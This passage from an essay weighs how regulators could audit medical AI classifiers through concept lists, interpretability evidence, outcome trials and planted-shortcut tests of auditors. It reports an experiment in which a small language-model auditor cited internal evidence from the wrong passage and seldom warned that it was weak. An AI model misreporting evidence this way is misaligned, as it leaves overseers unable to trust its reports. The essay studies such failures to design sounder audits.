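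Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would continually add replications, failed attempts and criticisms. Useful practices could then become guidelines for professional auditors. Their early examples of such practices, which would all suit a concept audit, include testing on randomly chosen data, running the same analysis on a random model, and following up a probe by changing the concept to see whether the output changes. But Lan and colleagues warn that nobody should treat such guidelines as proof of quality, or trust an auditing system before testing it in practice. This is a good reason not to write one method into law yet.

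The people or programs that read the evidence can also make mistakes. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, July 2026) tested this with a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as the auditor. Qwen reported on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. It always received the passage, but the additional evidence varied. Surface evidence consisted of key sentences and notes about them. Internal evidence described how a second language model, Gemma 2 2B, had processed the passage, and included sparse autoencoder features with readable names. As a control, some reports used internal evidence from the wrong passage.

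Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except in the last column. "Grounding" measures how well a report supported its claims with evidence from the passage.

| Additional evidence | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
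| Internal, wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal evidence alone made the reports less well grounded, although they cited more than twice as many pieces of evidence. Combining both kinds made the reports slightly more useful than surface evidence alone. But the combined package contained about seven times as much material, so the improvement may not come from the internals.

The most worrying result came from the control with the wrong passage. The auditor cited 96% of the available autoencoder features even though they belonged to another case. In 39 of the 60 reports, it was mostly right about the passage but seriously misused the evidence, and only three of those reports warned that the evidence was weak. Someone who checked only whether the conclusions sounded right could easily have accepted these reports.

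The experiment doesn't show that internals are useless in a concept audit. The answers were in the passages, so another model's activations could add little, whereas a concept audit is about the model itself. The auditor was also a small model, and human auditors might have been more careful. But regulators could use the same control by occasionally giving reviewers a file with evidence from the wrong model and checking whether anyone notices.

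### Is it enough to test outcomes?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that verified accuracy should matter more in medicine than explanations. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and that they have also relied on plausible theories that later proved wrong. If medical knowledge is this incomplete, careful testing may be a better guide than an explanation that makes sense to experts. London would still restrict a model to the tasks it has been tested on.

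This is a serious objection to a strict concept list, which holds a model to what experts currently believe. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reached a similar conclusion, recommending thorough testing on data from several sources and warning against making explanations compulsory. Oakden-Rayner had led the chest-drain study, which found the shortcut using only accuracy figures.

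The main reply is that a test can measure the wrong outcome. A trial would expose the chest-drain shortcut only if the researchers knew to test untreated patients separately.

A larger trial doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose a melanoma classifier normally finds 90% of melanomas but only 40% of those next to a band-aid. In a trial with 500 melanomas, 10 of them next to a band-aid, it would miss about five more because of the band-aids. Its overall sensitivity would fall from 90% to 89%, a drop well within the trial's margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. The researchers would see the problem only if they collected more such cases and reported them separately. They would know to do this if "band-aid" were on a concept list.

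Existing records can also make a dangerous rule look correct. In a project from the 1990s, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals treated these patients more intensively. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but doctors who used the model to decide whom to send home might have endangered patients with asthma. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the case in 2015 to argue for models that people can read.

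A list of concepts alone might not have caught this either. Doctors would have listed asthma as an expected concept, and the model did rely on it, but in the wrong direction. So each entry should also state whether the concept ought to raise or lower the score.

The comparison with aspirin is also imperfect, because aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital, whereas a model that relies on a particular scanner can fail when a hospital replaces that scanner. Companies update models much more often than manufacturers change a drug. London's argument is still a good reason to judge by outcomes whether a model is accurate enough. But the people measuring those outcomes need to know which patients and cues to examine, so a regulator could require a concept list even without an audit of internals.

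### What a filing could contain

A useful filing would turn each entry into a test that the model could fail. Here is an invented entry for a melanoma classifier:

- **Concept:** ruler.
- **Rule:** the classifier may use the scale to measure the lesion, but the ruler's presence must not affect the diagnosis.
- **Test:** paste rulers into 500 photographs in which the size of the lesion is already known. The diagnosis may change in at most 1% of them.
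- **Control:** the same test must detect a second classifier trained to rely on rulers.

The developer would submit these entries before training, or at least before examining the finished model. The table shows what else the filing could contain and how a developer could comply without learning much about the model.

| Part of the filing | Useful version | Empty version |
|---|---|---|
| List | Specific concepts, with the expected direction of each effect | "Clinically relevant features of the lesion" |
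| Forbidden concepts | Known artefacts and the ways in which the data sources differ | Cues that the model could never have learned |
| Test | Change one concept and measure the effect on the diagnosis | Show a few heatmaps that highlight the lesion |
| Examples | Pictures chosen before the test, partly by an outside body | Whichever pictures gave the best result |
| Controls | Classifiers with a known shortcut and classifiers with nothing to find | None |
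| Unlisted concepts | Every important one, with a decision and the reasons for it | A vague label such as "texture" that makes each one look expected |
| Updates | Repeat the tests after each retraining | Reuse the old report |

The choice of examples can do a lot of damage. Suppose a classifier relies on rulers, but an audit misses this 30% of the time, depending on which pictures define "ruler". If a developer tries ten sets of pictures and the results are independent, the chance of at least one clean result is:

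1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The developer could then submit that result without falsifying any data. To prevent this, a regulator could require developers to register the pictures in advance and report every test they run, or could choose some of the pictures itself.

Regulators could also test the auditors. They could send an auditor several classifiers, some with a planted shortcut, without saying which. If the auditor approved all of them, regulators would know that the audit couldn't detect the shortcuts. This would cost more than reading a report, but regulators could reuse the classifiers to test many auditors, as long as they kept the shortcuts secret.

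Vague entries are harder to check. "Texture of the lesion" is a legitimate concept, but a developer could use it to cover almost anything an autoencoder finds. A regulator could ask for two sets of pictures with each entry, one where the concept should change the answer and one where it should not. If the developer can't supply both, the entry is too vague to test.
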